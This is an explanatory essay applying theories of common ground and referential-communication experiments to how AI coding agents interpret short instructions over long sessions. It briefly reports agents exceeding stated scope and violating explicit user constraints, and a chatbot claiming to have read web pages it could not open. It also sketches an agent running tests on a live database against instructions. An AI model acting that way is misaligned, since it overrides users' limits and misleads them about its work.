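# Common ground and shared context in interpreting instructions to AI agents over long sessions

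## Short instructions in long agent sessions

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks over many steps by using tools such as file editing, shell commands or email. People now work with a single agent for hours at a time, and many of their messages are very short. *Programming by Chat* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 74,998 messages from developers to coding assistants, quotes one that reads in full "Nope, still gray." To act on that message, an assistant needs to know what came before it, such as its own attempt to change a colour.

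Common ground is what the participants in a conversation assume they share and can rely on without repeating. Between a user and an agent, it can include earlier messages, corrections, a file of project rules and the work they have just finished. Whether the agent interprets a short instruction correctly depends on how much of that material it still has when the instruction arrives, and on whether it identifies the parts relevant to the new request.

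### Agents, turns and sessions

The language model in an agent only turns text into more text. The software around it, called the harness, assembles the model's input, runs the tools and controls what the agent may do without asking. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven such systems and sums up the relation as "agent = model + harness".

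*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the parts of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, work together. The harness sends the model a text, and the model answers with either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. After a request, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the end of the text and sends everything to the model again. This repeats until the model produces a message for the user, which ends the turn. One turn can contain hundreds of tool calls, so turn 58 means the user's fifty-eighth message and all the work it sets off.

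A session is a continuous run of work between a user and an agent, from the first message to the close. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a new session starts without the conversation history of earlier ones, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. A user can also reopen an old session and continue with its history.

Most sessions are short. Tang, Xu and colleagues studied assistants built into code editors, where the median session had three user messages and the longest had 156. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions with more autonomous coding agents. These contain over 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls, an average of about 13 prompts per session and nine tool calls per prompt.

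Long sessions still account for a large share of messages. Tang, Xu and colleagues grouped the sessions of four or more messages by pattern, and one group of 896 sessions was notably long, with a median of 27 messages. These sessions mixed writing, debugging and checking code. They make up only 8% of all sessions in the data, but multiplying 896 by 27 gives about 24,000 messages, close to a third of the total. Both collections come from developers whose logs are public, so work on closed company code may look different.

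### What the model receives at each step

The model keeps nothing from one call to the next except what it learned in training. Bolin explains that every new message to Codex is therefore sent with the conversation history. The context window is the maximum amount of text a model can take in when it produces its next output. Developers measure it in tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* gives a limit of 1 million tokens for many of its current models.

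Part of the text is in place before the user types anything. The system prompt comes first and contains the agent maker's instructions on behaviour, tool use and the format of replies. Anthropic notes that users of Claude Code never see it. Next comes the project file, a text file of standing instructions stored with the project under a name such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. The agent reads this file in every session.

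Many agents also have persistent memory, meaning notes or records they carry from one session to the next. Claude Code writes its own notes as it works, on the user's preferences for example, and loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its memory file at the start of each session. Barbaste and colleagues found that in Codex, a background agent extracts and merges memories from recent sessions without asking for approval, whereas Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, puts the notes it extracts from past sessions in an inbox for the user to review.

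The session then fills the window with the user's messages, the model's replies, and its tool calls and their outputs, such as file contents and test results. Codex gives each item a role that determines how much weight it should have, with system highest, followed by developer, user and assistant. The standing instructions that Codex gathers from the user's files have the user role, as typed messages do, so the ranking alone does not settle a conflict between the two.

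The user sees only some of this text. Tang, Xu and colleagues found developers asking questions such as "is your task finished?", and suggest that the record had become too long and dense to inspect directly. The model, in turn, has no record of what a developer did outside the session unless somebody supplies it, which is why one developer in the same study mentioned having restarted the editor.

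When a long session nears the limit of the context window, the harness replaces the older part with a summary so work can continue. This is called compaction. Seven of the eleven systems that Barbaste and colleagues examined do it automatically at a set threshold. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost.

### How much the messages leave out

In *Programming by Chat*, 33.77% of messages had 50 characters or fewer. Opening messages averaged 1,003 characters and later ones 499. After the initial drop, messages grew longer again over the course of a session, and a larger share of them reported a failure. Many of those reports contain pasted error logs, so very long messages occur alongside the short ones.

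Tang, Xu and colleagues also labelled each message by what the developer was doing with it. About 1.5% of messages fall into two categories of terse commands that rely "entirely on session context", such as "fix it" and "edit it". Another 5.5% are bare requests to continue. The total share of messages that depend on earlier ones is higher, since many messages with some content of their own also do. The labels cannot show how far back in the session the needed context lies, because the model that assigned them was given only the current message, the one before it and the assistant's latest reply.

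Attempts to reuse old messages also give evidence of this dependence. Kim, Wu and Kim (2026), in *SWE-WhatIf*, wanted to replay recorded sessions with new agents but could not simply resend the users' messages. For example, a complaint that the agent committed a change too early (saved it to the project's history) makes no sense to an agent that has not committed anything. One of the simulated users they compared worked from a script of the real user's messages, each with a condition for sending it. In 96% of its replays, at least once no scripted message fitted the new situation, so the simulated user accepted whatever the new agent had done or told it to continue.

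Material outside the conversation may also shorten messages. *Codified Context* (2026) describes 283 sessions on one project in which agents started with a large body of written background. Over 80% of the human prompts were 100 words or fewer, which the paper presents as consistent with the idea that loading background in advance reduces the need for explanation. This is weak support because 100 words is not very short and the paper gives no comparable figure for work without the background.

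### A constructed example

In this constructed example, a developer is three hours into work on the billing code of an online shop. At turn 3 the developer told the agent to use a copy of the customer database and never the live one. By turn 20 the agent had renamed some functions, and the developer objected, "no, keep the old names". At turn 31 the agent asked whether to send out the finished version, and the developer answered, "yes, push it to the test server". According to the project file, all amounts are in cents. By turn 57 the agent had changed how the code rounds charges to customers, and the developer was happy with the result. At turn 58 the developer writes, "same for refunds, then push".

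Those 27 characters leave at least five things for the agent to supply.

| What turn 58 leaves open | Likely answer | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Which method "same" means | The new way of rounding, now for refunds | The agent's edits and replies just before turn 58 |
| Which function names to use | The existing ones | The correction at turn 20 |
| Which database to test against | The copy | The instruction at turn 3 |
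| Which unit the amounts are in | Cents | The project file |
| Which server to push to | The test server | The permission at turn 31 |

Only two of the five gaps show in the wording. "Same" and "push" are incomplete, so an agent that reads closely has a reason to look for what they refer to. No word in turn 58 points to the names, the database or the unit, so an agent could interpret every word correctly and still run its refund tests on live customer records.

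*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) calls a user's message self-contained if it determines the right response on its own, and referential if the right response depends on something that exists only in the agent's earlier output. "Same for refunds" is referential in this sense. The distinction doesn't cover the ban on the live database, because the ban comes from the user's own words 55 turns earlier.

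The five pieces also differ in how easily the agent could find them again. The old names and the new rounding method are in the code, and the agent can reopen the project file at any time. The instruction at turn 3 and the permission at turn 31 may exist only in the conversation. A settings file might list both databases and both servers without showing which ones the developer has allowed.

Some of these answers are also less certain than others. "Never" at turn 3 is clear enough. The correction at turn 20 was about existing functions, so it leaves open what to call a new one that refunds might need. The "yes" at turn 31 answered a question about one particular version, 27 turns ago. The verb "push" is ambiguous too, because programmers also use it for sending saved changes to a shared code repository. Here it most likely refers to the test server, but the agent has to infer that.

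### Two opposite failures

An agent can go wrong on turn 58 by losing context. If compaction drops the instruction from turn 3, or if the model fails to act on it while it is still in the context window, the agent may connect to whichever database is listed first in the settings.

The agent can also go wrong by applying context where it does not hold. It might take "keep the old names" as a reason to put new refund code into a function whose name no longer fits, or treat the permission at turn 31 as permission to push to any server. Persistent memory can carry the error into later projects, for example if a note that this user wants old names kept turns up a month later in a project where the user wants everything renamed.

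Deleting earlier messages to remove an agent's mistakes can also remove information the agent still needs. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* describes an agent that wrongly concludes that a prepaid balance is zero. The mistake stays in the context and influences a later answer even after the user has corrected it. Deleting the agent's earlier replies removes the mistake, but also the record that the agent had already recommended a restart, so the agent recommends it again.

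It is hard to tell from logs how often each failure happens in ordinary use. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, examined 20,574 sessions and extracted 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly objected to something a coding agent had done. The agent had violated an explicit constraint in 38% of the episodes, misread what the developer wanted in 27%, and gone beyond the stated scope in 10%, with some episodes in more than one category. A violated constraint may or may not have still been in the context window. The count also misses cases where the developer fixed the problem without objecting or never noticed it.

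Agents seldom check their interpretation of an instruction before acting on it. In the Claude Code sessions that Baumann and colleagues analysed, the agent asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted it or pushed back in about half of their prompts. So the developer would probably discover a wrong guess about turn 58 only after the agent had acted on it, and the damage would depend on which of the five pieces was wrong. Claude Code takes a snapshot of each file before editing it, so the developer could quickly restore the old function names. According to Anthropic, those snapshots do not cover actions on remote databases or deployments.

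## What makes information common ground

Two people can have the same information without it being common ground between them. Bart Geurts opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) with an example in which Betty emails Fred that she will be in town tomorrow, then sends the same message to Barney. Both men now know about the visit, but neither knows that the other does. If Betty instead addresses a single email to both, each can see that the other received it, and her visit becomes common ground between them.

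The difference affects what Fred can leave unsaid. After the joint email, he can write to Barney, "Shall we take her to dinner?" and expect Barney to know whom he means. After the separate emails, Barney has the same facts but no good reason to connect Fred's message with Betty.

Information is merely available to people who could look it up but haven't, such as a line in an unopened log file. It is shared if both parties have it. It is mutual, or common ground, only if both have it and it is open between them that they do. Theories of common ground differ mainly in how they define "open between them".

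### Accepted propositions and the context set

*Common Ground* (Stalnaker, 2002) gives an influential definition. A proposition, meaning a claim that can be true or false, is common ground in a group if all members accept it for the purpose of the conversation, all believe that all accept it, all believe that all believe that all accept it, and so on. To accept a proposition is to treat it as true for some reason, usually but not always because one believes it. In one example, Alice mentions "the man drinking a martini" and Bob knows that the glass contains Perrier. Bob may let this pass because he can tell whom she means. It is then common ground that the man is drinking a martini, even though Bob believes he isn't.

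Stalnaker represents common ground as a context set, the set of possible worlds (complete ways things might be) that fit everything the participants accept. He explains in *Assertion Revisited* that to assert a proposition is to propose removing from this set the worlds in which it is false.

Suppose a developer and an agent are working on the billing code from the earlier example, and only three yes-or-no questions matter: whether amounts are in cents, whether the refund tests pass, and whether the test server is running. That gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible worlds. Both accept that amounts are in cents, which leaves four. The agent then reports that the refund tests pass. If the developer accepts the report, they both rule out the two worlds in which the tests fail. The two that remain differ only in whether the server is running.

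If the developer answers "no, they don't", the agent's report does not remove those two worlds, but both parties now take for granted that the agent made it. Stalnaker calls this a manifest event, one that everyone involved recognises as soon as it happens.

A speaker presupposes what she believes is common ground, and presupposing something can also add it to the common ground. If Alice says that she has to pick up her sister at the airport, Bob learns that she has a sister and normally accepts it without comment. Likewise, a developer who writes "the staging server is down again" informs the agent that a staging server exists and has failed before. So an unfamiliar presupposition does not always mean that the agent has lost earlier context.

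Geurts points out two weaknesses in treating common ground as only a set of worlds. One is that the set is the same whether people have information in common or merely share it. In the Fred and Barney example, the set contains the worlds in which Betty is in town tomorrow, however many emails she sent. The difference between common and shared information has to come from the beliefs about beliefs in Stalnaker's definition.

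The other weakness concerns promises and commands, and it matters more for agents because so many messages to them are instructions. "Never use the live database" does not describe how things are, so removing the worlds in which the agent uses it would turn the instruction into a prediction. Some theorists have added a separate to-do list for commands, but Geurts considers this ad hoc because the list makes no essential use of the original framework.

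### The regress and the appeal to shared evidence

The words "and so on" in Stalnaker's definition stand for an infinite list of beliefs. A story in Clark and Marshall's *Definite reference and mutual knowledge* (1981) suggests that no finite list is enough. Ann wants to ask Bob whether he has ever seen the movie showing at the Roxy tonight. The morning paper lists *A Day at the Races*, and they discuss it. A later edition corrects the listing to *Monkey Business*. If only Ann sees the correction, Bob will think of the wrong film.

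Suppose Bob saw the correction first and circled it in red. Ann later finds his circle, but Bob does not know that she has seen the late edition. Both know which film is showing, and Ann knows that Bob knows. Bob will still probably think she means *A Day at the Races*, because as far as he can tell she believes it is on. Clark and Marshall add another level of knowledge in each new version of the story and show that a misunderstanding is still possible every time. Ann therefore seems to need infinitely many checks before she can speak, yet people produce phrases like hers in seconds. Clark and Marshall call this the mutual knowledge paradox.

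Cutting the list off after a few levels does not help much. Clark (2025), in *Common Ground*, counts 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 30 propositions for two people and four levels. For a guide with nine tourists, the total is over 11,000, which he finds implausible as a description of anyone's thinking.

Clark and Marshall's answer is that people look for a suitable piece of evidence and do not work through the list. Clark's 1996 chapter *Common ground* sets out the conditions, which come from the philosopher David Lewis. A proposition p is common ground in a group if there is some basis b such that:

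1. everyone in the group has information that b holds;
2. b indicates to everyone that everyone has this information;
3. b indicates to everyone that p.

Clark illustrates this with a conch shell that he and his son are examining on a beach. The basis is the scene in front of them. Each of them sees it, and each can tell from it that the other sees it too and that there is a shell between them. Clark and Marshall call this perceptual copresence. Conversation can provide a basis in the same way, since speaker and listener both witness each utterance. Either person could infer the higher levels ("he knows that I know that he knows"), but neither has to.

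Information is common ground only if both people rely on the same basis for treating it as shared. Clark imagines that he and his son each take it to be common ground that Clark will be home at six. Clark believes this because of a note he left, which his son never read. His son believes it because of another note, which Clark never received. They happen to agree, but neither is justified in treating the plan as common ground.

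Evidence also varies in quality. Looking at the shell together is excellent evidence that Clark and his son both know it is there, but poor evidence that they both know its age. People act on their own estimates of what is common ground, which can be wrong. Clark may think he and his son agree that it is a snail shell, and realize they don't only when his son asks, "What snail shell?"

Geurts thinks the worry about infinite checking is overstated, since a single short sentence can represent the whole infinite list. He thinks the real difficulty is whether a person can have infinitely many distinct beliefs. Lewis avoids this by talking about reasons to believe rather than beliefs. The joint email gives Fred reason to believe that Barney knows, that Barney knows that Fred knows, and so on without end, but Fred will form only the first few of these beliefs.

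### Personal and communal common ground

Clark distinguishes two kinds of common ground by the evidence behind them. Personal common ground rests on experiences that particular people have shared, especially their conversations. Communal common ground rests on belonging to the same community. For example, two ophthalmologists who have never met can assume they both know the anatomy and vocabulary of the eye once each knows the other's profession.

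People can tell what group a partner belongs to without being told. In an experiment by Clark and Ellen Isaacs, one person told another how to arrange postcards of New York landmarks. After two cards, participants could tell 85% of the time whether their partner was a New Yorker. The clues included calling a building by its name and describing what the picture looked like.

The instruction "Same for refunds, then push" relies on both kinds of common ground. Programmers in general know what "push" can mean, but "same" refers to something this developer and this agent have just done. According to Clark, people need two sorts of memory for this, an encyclopedia for communities and a diary of events they took part in with others. In an agent, what the model learned in training serves as the encyclopedia and the session record as the diary. This is why an agent that has lost the early part of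 a session to compaction still has its general knowledge of what pushing to a server involves, but may no longer have the name of the server the developer approved.

### Common ground as commitments

Geurts's own account replaces beliefs with commitments, which are obligations one person has toward another. He writes C*xy*(p) to mean that x has a commitment to y that p is true. x and y share a commitment to p if C*xy*(p) and C*yx*(p) both hold.

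Suppose the agent tells the developer that the refund tests pass. If the developer answers "great", they share a commitment to that claim, and either can build on it. If the developer answers "are you sure? They fail on my machine", only the agent is committed to it. The developer still accepts that the agent has made this commitment and can hold the agent to it.

This kind of acceptance differs from Stalnaker's, and Geurts makes a general principle of it. Nobody can have a commitment to another person unless that person accepts that they have it:

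If C*xy*(p), then C*yx*(C*xy*(p)).

Under a further principle, stacking, anyone with a commitment is also committed to having it: if C*xy*(p), then C*xy*(C*xy*(p)). Together, the two principles commit both parties to the fact that x is committed to p. The same reasoning applies to each new commitment, without end. This infinite series is harmless because people can have commitments without thinking about them.

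On this view, sharing a commitment is the same as having it as common ground. Fred and Barney can share information by accident, as they do after the separate emails, but they can't share a commitment to each other that way.

Commitments also cover instructions and promises, which are hard to represent in the context set. If Fred promises Wilma that he will mow the lawn, he has to mow it and avoid saying or implying that he won't. An agent that answers "understood" to the ban on the live database takes on similar obligations.

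Following the philosopher Margaret Gilbert, Geurts adds that a promise takes effect only if the other person does something to accept it. Face to face, a nod is enough. Agents often post a plan and carry on while the user is away from the screen, and the user's silence is then little evidence of agreement.

### Hard cases with agents

Suppose a developer asks why refunds are failing. The agent reads a log of 3,000 lines and finds that a security certificate has expired. The log is now in the agent's context window, but the developer has never seen it, so it fails the first condition above and is not common ground. If the developer could open the log with one click, its contents would be available but still not common ground. If the developer read it in another program, both would have the information, but they would be in the same position as Fred and Barney after the separate emails. A one-sentence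 report from the agent would make the expired certificate common ground, though not the rest of the log.

An agent can use the log successfully without keeping track of this difference. *Unconfounding Common Ground*, a paper on experiments with human speakers, argues that a proper test must keep the information constant and vary only whether it is common. For an agent, the test could compare two sessions with the same log in the context window, where the agent has reported the finding in only one. An agent that tracks common ground should explain the certificate problem in the session without a report, and could refer to it briefly in the other.

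A user can also forget something that is still in the transcript. At turn 3 the developer banned the live database, but by turn 58, three hours later, they no longer remember doing so. The ban was common ground at turn 3, but the developer no longer presupposes it in Stalnaker's sense, so the agent has no good reason to interpret new wording as an allusion to it. On Geurts's account, however, forgetting the ban would not cancel it, because a commitment is not a state of mind. The agent can respect both points by continuing to use the copy and explaining in its reply that it did so because of the earlier instruction. The ban is then common ground again, and the developer has a chance to lift it.

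A user may wrongly assume that the agent remembers an earlier chat. Stalnaker calls a context defective if the participants' beliefs about the common ground are not all correct. Some defects are easy to repair. In one example, Bob knows exactly what Alice wrongly presupposes about a martini, so he can correct her or play along. He can do neither if she says "she is the senior senator" with a gesture so vague that he doesn't know which woman she means. An agent without the earlier chat has the same difficulty when a user asks it to "finish the code we were working on". It can tell that the user is relying on something, but not what.

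In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025, revised 2026), O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues looked for mistaken assumptions of this kind in real chats. They started with 11,429 conversations involving Python code from 2023 and 2024, all with a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each conversation was a separate session and users could not create accounts, so anyone who expected the chatbot to remember an earlier chat was wrong. The researchers used language models to pick out likely cases, and had 754 hand-checked conversations after cleaning the data. In 450 of these, the user seemed to assume at least one ability that the chatbot lacked. The most common was internet access, in 221 conversations, while only eight involved memory of an earlier session.

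In one of the eight, a user pasted in a script and asked to continue earlier work. When the chatbot described the script in general terms, the user objected, "no, i gave you the script already", and seemed to expect it to know how they had been working together. In another, a user said that a laptop had died during a conversation about physics, and the chatbot asked whether the user would like to continue. The chatbot was treating the old conversation as common ground, although only the user had any record of it.

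The count of eight is a lower bound. The screening may have missed cases, and the researchers left out users who mentioned an earlier chat but also pasted in the relevant parts. Users who relied on an old conversation without mentioning it can't be identified. With current agents that have persistent memory, the user's assumption that the agent remembers an earlier chat may be partly true. The agent might have a note about the script but nothing about the discussion that led to it.

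Five other users tried to reset the conversation by sending a message such as "clear", which did not work. O'Brien and colleagues could not tell whether these users noticed. Any who did not would have thought the earlier turns were gone when the model was still receiving them, which is the opposite mistake from expecting the model to have a memory it lacks.

### Whether a transcript in the context window is enough

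A transcript that fits in the context window may not all be common ground, even though the user and the agent produced it together. The argument that it is all common ground depends on four premises, and each is open to objection.

1. *The user and the agent both have the information in the transcript.* Users skim long replies, leave tool outputs unopened and forget what they wrote hours ago. Text in the context window is available to the model, but the model may fail to use it.

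2. *Each can tell that the other has it.* The agent has no evidence that the user read a message until the user responds to it. The user cannot see the context window, and so may not know whether a particular turn is still there. The agent's replies are an unreliable guide to what it has. O'Brien and colleagues found an explicit statement of inability in only 138 of the 450 conversations in which a user assumed a missing ability. In some of the others, the chatbot claimed to have read web pages that it could not open.

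3. *The transcript indicates the same thing to both.* People can take the same words differently. In an example of Stalnaker's, a policeman tells a driver that his licence requires him to wear glasses. The driver replies, "I've got contacts", and the policeman answers that he doesn't care whom the driver knows. "Keep the old names" at turn 20 could go wrong in a similar way if the developer meant a few particular functions and the agent took it as a rule for all code.

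4. *A language model can be a party to common ground.* On Stalnaker's definition a party must accept propositions and have beliefs about what others accept, and it is disputed whether language models have beliefs at all.

The objections to the first three premises limit common ground between users and agents to parts of the transcript. The evidence that something is common ground is strong for a message the user has just typed, or for a reply the user has answered in a way that shows understanding, but weak for the middle of a long report that got no response. People deal with such doubts through grounding, the back-and-forth by which they check that they have understood each other well enough for current purposes.

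### Artificial agents as parties to common ground

Better evidence about who read what would not settle the fourth premise. In his 2025 entry, Clark maintains that people tacitly know artificial agents are not real agents, but go along with the pretense that they are talking to a real agent of a nonstandard type and try to build common ground that fits it. He expects this common ground to be limited. Chatbots have no childhood, hometown or career, which restricts personal common ground, and the only community they share with English-speaking users is English speakers. A nuclear physicist therefore has to wonder whether a chatbot can discuss quarks as a colleague would.

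Clark's point about biography has less force for long working sessions. He defines personal common ground as coming from joint experiences, and a session with hundreds of edits and test runs provides many to refer back to. The developer can write "same for refunds" without knowing the agent's biography. Clark's point about communities is stronger. A physicist who learns that someone else is a physicist can infer roughly what that person does and doesn't know. No such label exists for an agent, which may explain a specialised theorem correctly but have no information about an office routine that every new employee learns in a week.

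Geurts developed his account for people, but an observer can also apply it to a transcript. The observer might record that the developer banned the live database and the agent agreed, that the agent reported passing tests and the developer disputed it, and that the agent proposed a plan which nobody approved. Each entry describes something one party did toward the other, so the observer can list them all without deciding whether the model believes anything. The list indicates what either party can rely on in the next message and which of the agent's actions would break an agreement.

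One difficulty with this reply is that commitments exist so that people can hold each other to them. A person who breaks a promise can lose trust or owe compensation, but when an agent breaks one, the user or perhaps the company that runs the agent bears the consequences. Commitments may also predict less about an agent than about a person. Geurts suggests that among people mutual commitment normally comes with mutual belief, at least on matters of practical relevance, so someone who agrees to a rule usually has it in mind. An agent's "understood" at turn 3 creates the same entry in the record but is weaker evidence that the agent will still follow the ban at turn 58.

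## Why partners' instructions get shorter, and who can still follow them

Partners who refer to the same thing repeatedly use fewer words for it each time, because their earlier exchanges have settled what the short version means. People who missed those exchanges, or only listened in, often have trouble following. Psychologists have measured both effects with a matching game.

### Twelve figures, six trials

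In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) seated two students on opposite sides of a screen. Each had the same 12 cards showing tangrams, abstract figures made from seven simple shapes. One student, the director, had the cards in a fixed order, and the other, the matcher, had to arrange their own cards in the same order. They could talk as much as they needed. Each pair did this six times, with the cards in a new order each time. Eight pairs took part, and they misplaced only 2% of the cards.

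Directors used an average of 41 words per figure on the first trial and 8 on the sixth, with the steepest drop between the first and second. The number of turns a director took per figure fell from 3.7 to about one. One director identified the same figure in these words:

| Trial | Director's description |
|---|---|
| 1 | "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front" |
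| 2 | "the person ice skating that has two arms?" |
| 3 | "the person ice skating, with two arms" |
| 4 to 6 | "the ice skater" |

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs attribute the drop to a process of presentation and acceptance. The director presents a description, and the matcher accepts it, questions it or suggests another. Simply going on to the next card counts as acceptance. Once both believe the matcher has understood, later descriptions can build on the accepted one. Matchers asked for more detail on 36% of the figures in trial 1 and on 3% in trial 6.

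Descriptions became 4.6 words shorter with each position in trial 1, but only 0.4 words shorter in trial 6, because by then the pair had names that worked however many cards were left. If descriptions got shorter only because fewer cards remained, the rate should have been the same in every trial. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs also point to a 1964 experiment by Krauss and Weinheimer, in which speakers shortened their descriptions only if the listener could talk back.

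This predicts shorter references, but not necessarily shorter messages. Tangram pairs discuss the same 12 figures throughout, while developers move on to new problems, which may be why developers' messages get longer again later in a session. In the billing example, the developer might explain a rounding method at length once and later call it "the new rounding", even in a long message.

### Agreed names

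Partners often keep an agreed name even when a simpler one would do, as Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark showed in *Conceptual Pacts and Lexical Choice in Conversation* (1996). Speakers describing a set of cards could say "the shoe" when the set contained only one, but needed a more exact name, such as "the pennyloafer", when it contained several. After using the exact name for a while, they tended to keep it when they returned to a set with a single shoe. Brennan and Clark call such an agreement a conceptual pact because the partners have settled on a way of thinking about the object as well as a word for it.

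The pact is specific to the pair that made it. When Brennan and Clark gave some directors a new matcher, those directors were less likely to keep the agreed term. According to *Global Similarities and Multifaceted Differences in the Production of Partner-Specific Referential Pacts*, matchers are also less likely to expect the term from a new speaker.

A pact with one partner about what to call something can survive a newer pact with someone else. *The Role of Metarepresentation in the Production and Resolution of Referring Expressions* describes a study by Stellmann and Brennan in which speakers spent four rounds with one partner and the next four with another. With the second partner, one figure came to be called "the anchor", but when the first partner came back, speakers returned smoothly to the name they had used before. If people treat agents the same way, an agent that works for two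 developers on one project can't assume that both mean the same thing by "the cleanup script", or that the most recent use of the phrase shows what it means now.

Pacts can also extend to new objects. In *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents* (2025), 151 pairs described one set of tangrams, then played a matching game with a different set. The conventions they formed in the game carried over to figures that were not in the game. A developer may likewise expect a name agreed on for one part of the code to apply to a similar part.

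### People who only listen

In 1989, Schober and Clark tested whether hearing the whole conversation is enough to follow the instructions. Overhearers tried to match the same cards as the matcher but could not speak to the director. Matchers were nearly perfect, while overhearers placed about 80% of the cards correctly in the first round and about 90% by the fourth, according to the summary in *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025).

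The director and matcher move on when the matcher has understood, whether or not the overhearer has. An overhearer who needs one more detail can't ask for it, so they fall behind or pick the wrong card.

People who began listening in the third round did worse still, getting 68% to 73% correct, even when they could stop and restart the recording. They heard the short names without the longer descriptions those names came from.

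### Partners who join later

*Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation* (Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark, 1992) studied what directors do when their partner changes. A director completed six trials with one matcher and then six more with a second, using the same 12 figures. The second matcher had spent the first six trials in one of four positions. Each position had eight groups of three students.

| Second matcher's position during the first six trials | Words per figure, last trial with first matcher | Words per figure, first trial with second matcher | Definite descriptions, first trial with second matcher |
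|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the director, as a silent participant | 9 | 15 | 86% |
| In another room, watching and hearing everything on a monitor | 11 | 23 | 50% |
| In the same room, hearing everything but unable to see the figures | 10 | 46 | 18% |
| In another room, doing something else | 8 | 30 | 10% |

Definite descriptions, such as "the stair climber", present a figure as already familiar. Directors used them freely with the silent participant from the first card, before that person had shown any understanding. With someone who had heard the conversation without seeing the figures, directors mostly started again with phrases such as "someone that looks like". An overheard label is little use to a person who doesn't know which figure it belongs to.

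The newcomers who had heard nothing let us separate the effect of common ground from that of the director's own practice. In the first trial, directors needed 30 words per figure with these newcomers, compared with 41 with the original matcher, so they did not simply announce the labels they already had. After that trial, the directors' earlier experience made almost no difference. *From partners to populations* (2021) describes the same pattern in later experiments, where speakers return to longer descriptions with a new partner and then shorten them again.

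Comparing the silent participant with the person at the monitor comes close to the test proposed in *Unconfounding Common Ground*, because both newcomers had seen and heard everything and the director knew they had. Yet the first trial took 70 seconds with the silent participant and 128 with the person at the monitor. The difference in word count fell just short of statistical significance. Sitting together also allowed eye contact, which Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark consider part of what makes someone a participant.

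### An inference about agents and transcripts

None of these experiments involved AI agents, so applying their findings to an agent that reads a transcript is an inference. That agent might be a new session with an old log, a helper that the main agent starts for a subtask, or the original agent after compaction.

The comparison with overhearers is imperfect. The agent in the original session reads the conversation as text at every step, so a new session that receives the complete log, including tool outputs, has nearly the same material. Unlike an overhearer, it can also ask the user questions. The human results therefore give little reason to expect a large loss in this case.

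These findings give more reason to expect trouble when an agent is missing part of the history. An agent that receives only the latest messages resembles the people who began listening in round three. An agent that receives the chat but not the files under discussion resembles the bystander who couldn't see the figures. A helper agent told to "use the copy" may not be able to work out which database that means or ask the developer.

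Directors gave longer descriptions because they knew their partner had changed, and a developer who opens a new session has the same reason to explain more. After compaction, however, the conversation continues on the same screen, so the developer may keep writing "the new rounding" to an agent that no longer has the explanation. Compaction is therefore the riskiest of the three cases if the summary leaves out what the short names mean.

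*It Couldn't Help But Overhear* (2024) applies the same distinction to training. A model that learns from recorded conversations is in an overhearer's position, because it cannot interrupt the speakers to check what they meant.

Wang and colleagues tested models as overhearers, using 80 unpublished dialogues from 2001 in which ten pairs of students matched pictures of dogs and baskets over four rounds each. Seven vision-language models, which take in images as well as text, each received a transcript and a numbered picture of the objects. Across rounds and starting points, the three best models averaged between 46% and 76% correct, while the students had scored 100%. No model improved consistently as it read more rounds by the same pair, whereas Schober and Clark's human overhearers did.

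The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of how current models would do. The scores also don't separate failures to read the picture from failures to understand the speakers. The students could talk to each other, so a fairer comparison would be with people who only overheard the same dialogues.

### Whether listeners start from their own perspective

The matching games show that people adapt to their partners, but not how soon common ground affects the way they interpret a sentence. To test this, Keysar, Barr and colleagues (2000) tracked listeners' eyes in *Taking Perspective in Conversation*. The listener followed a director's instructions to move objects around a grid of 16 slots. Some slots were covered at the back, so the director could not see what was in them. In one grid, the listener saw three candles and the director saw only the two larger ones.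 When the director asked for "the small candle", he could not have meant the smallest one, because it was hidden from him.

Listeners often looked at the hidden object anyway, on average about 0.6 seconds before they first looked at the right one. They reached for it in 23% of trials and usually moved it. They never reached for the hidden object when it was something unrelated, such as a toy monkey. In a second experiment, the listeners hid the objects themselves, which left no doubt about what the director could see, but they still reached for them in 20% of trials. Keysar and colleagues conclude that people occasionally interpret words from their own perspective first and then use common ground to correct mistakes.

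The set-up favoured such mistakes, because the hidden candle matched the words "small candle" better than the right one did. *Are you thinking what I'm thinking?* describes an experiment by Heller and colleagues with a different result. The listener could see a big box and a small one, but the speaker could see only the big one and so had no reason to call it big. On hearing "pick up the big...", listeners ruled out that box before the speaker had finished, which means they were using the speaker's perspective from the start.

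A middle position fits both results. *Probabilistic weighting of perspectives in dyadic communication* models people as weighing their own and their partner's perspectives at once, and suggests that they sometimes give their own more weight. In *Why are listeners sometimes (but not always) egocentric?*, Wang, Ciranova and colleagues (2020) found that one worked example of how to reason from the speaker's view greatly improved listeners' performance, although they still made some errors.

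Tool output that the user has not seen is the agent's equivalent of a hidden slot. Suppose the agent's test run shows two failures, one in the refund code and one in the login code, and the agent reports only the first. If the user then writes "fix the failing test", both failures fit the instruction, but only the refund failure is common ground.

### Language models and references to earlier talk

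*Frame of Reference* (Mohapatra, Charlot and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can follow references such as "that restaurant next to the museum that we went to". Its benchmark, IndiRef, has 400 questions about recorded dialogues in which two people either move through different rooms and try to meet, or compare nearly identical pictures. Each question identifies something by when it came up, where it was, what it was like, or what a speaker had only implied. In a check, human participants answered with 87.5% accuracy.

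The questions also test whether the model can track which participant had which experience. "The second house that I visited" and "the second house that you visited" refer to different houses, and the model has to answer as the other participant.

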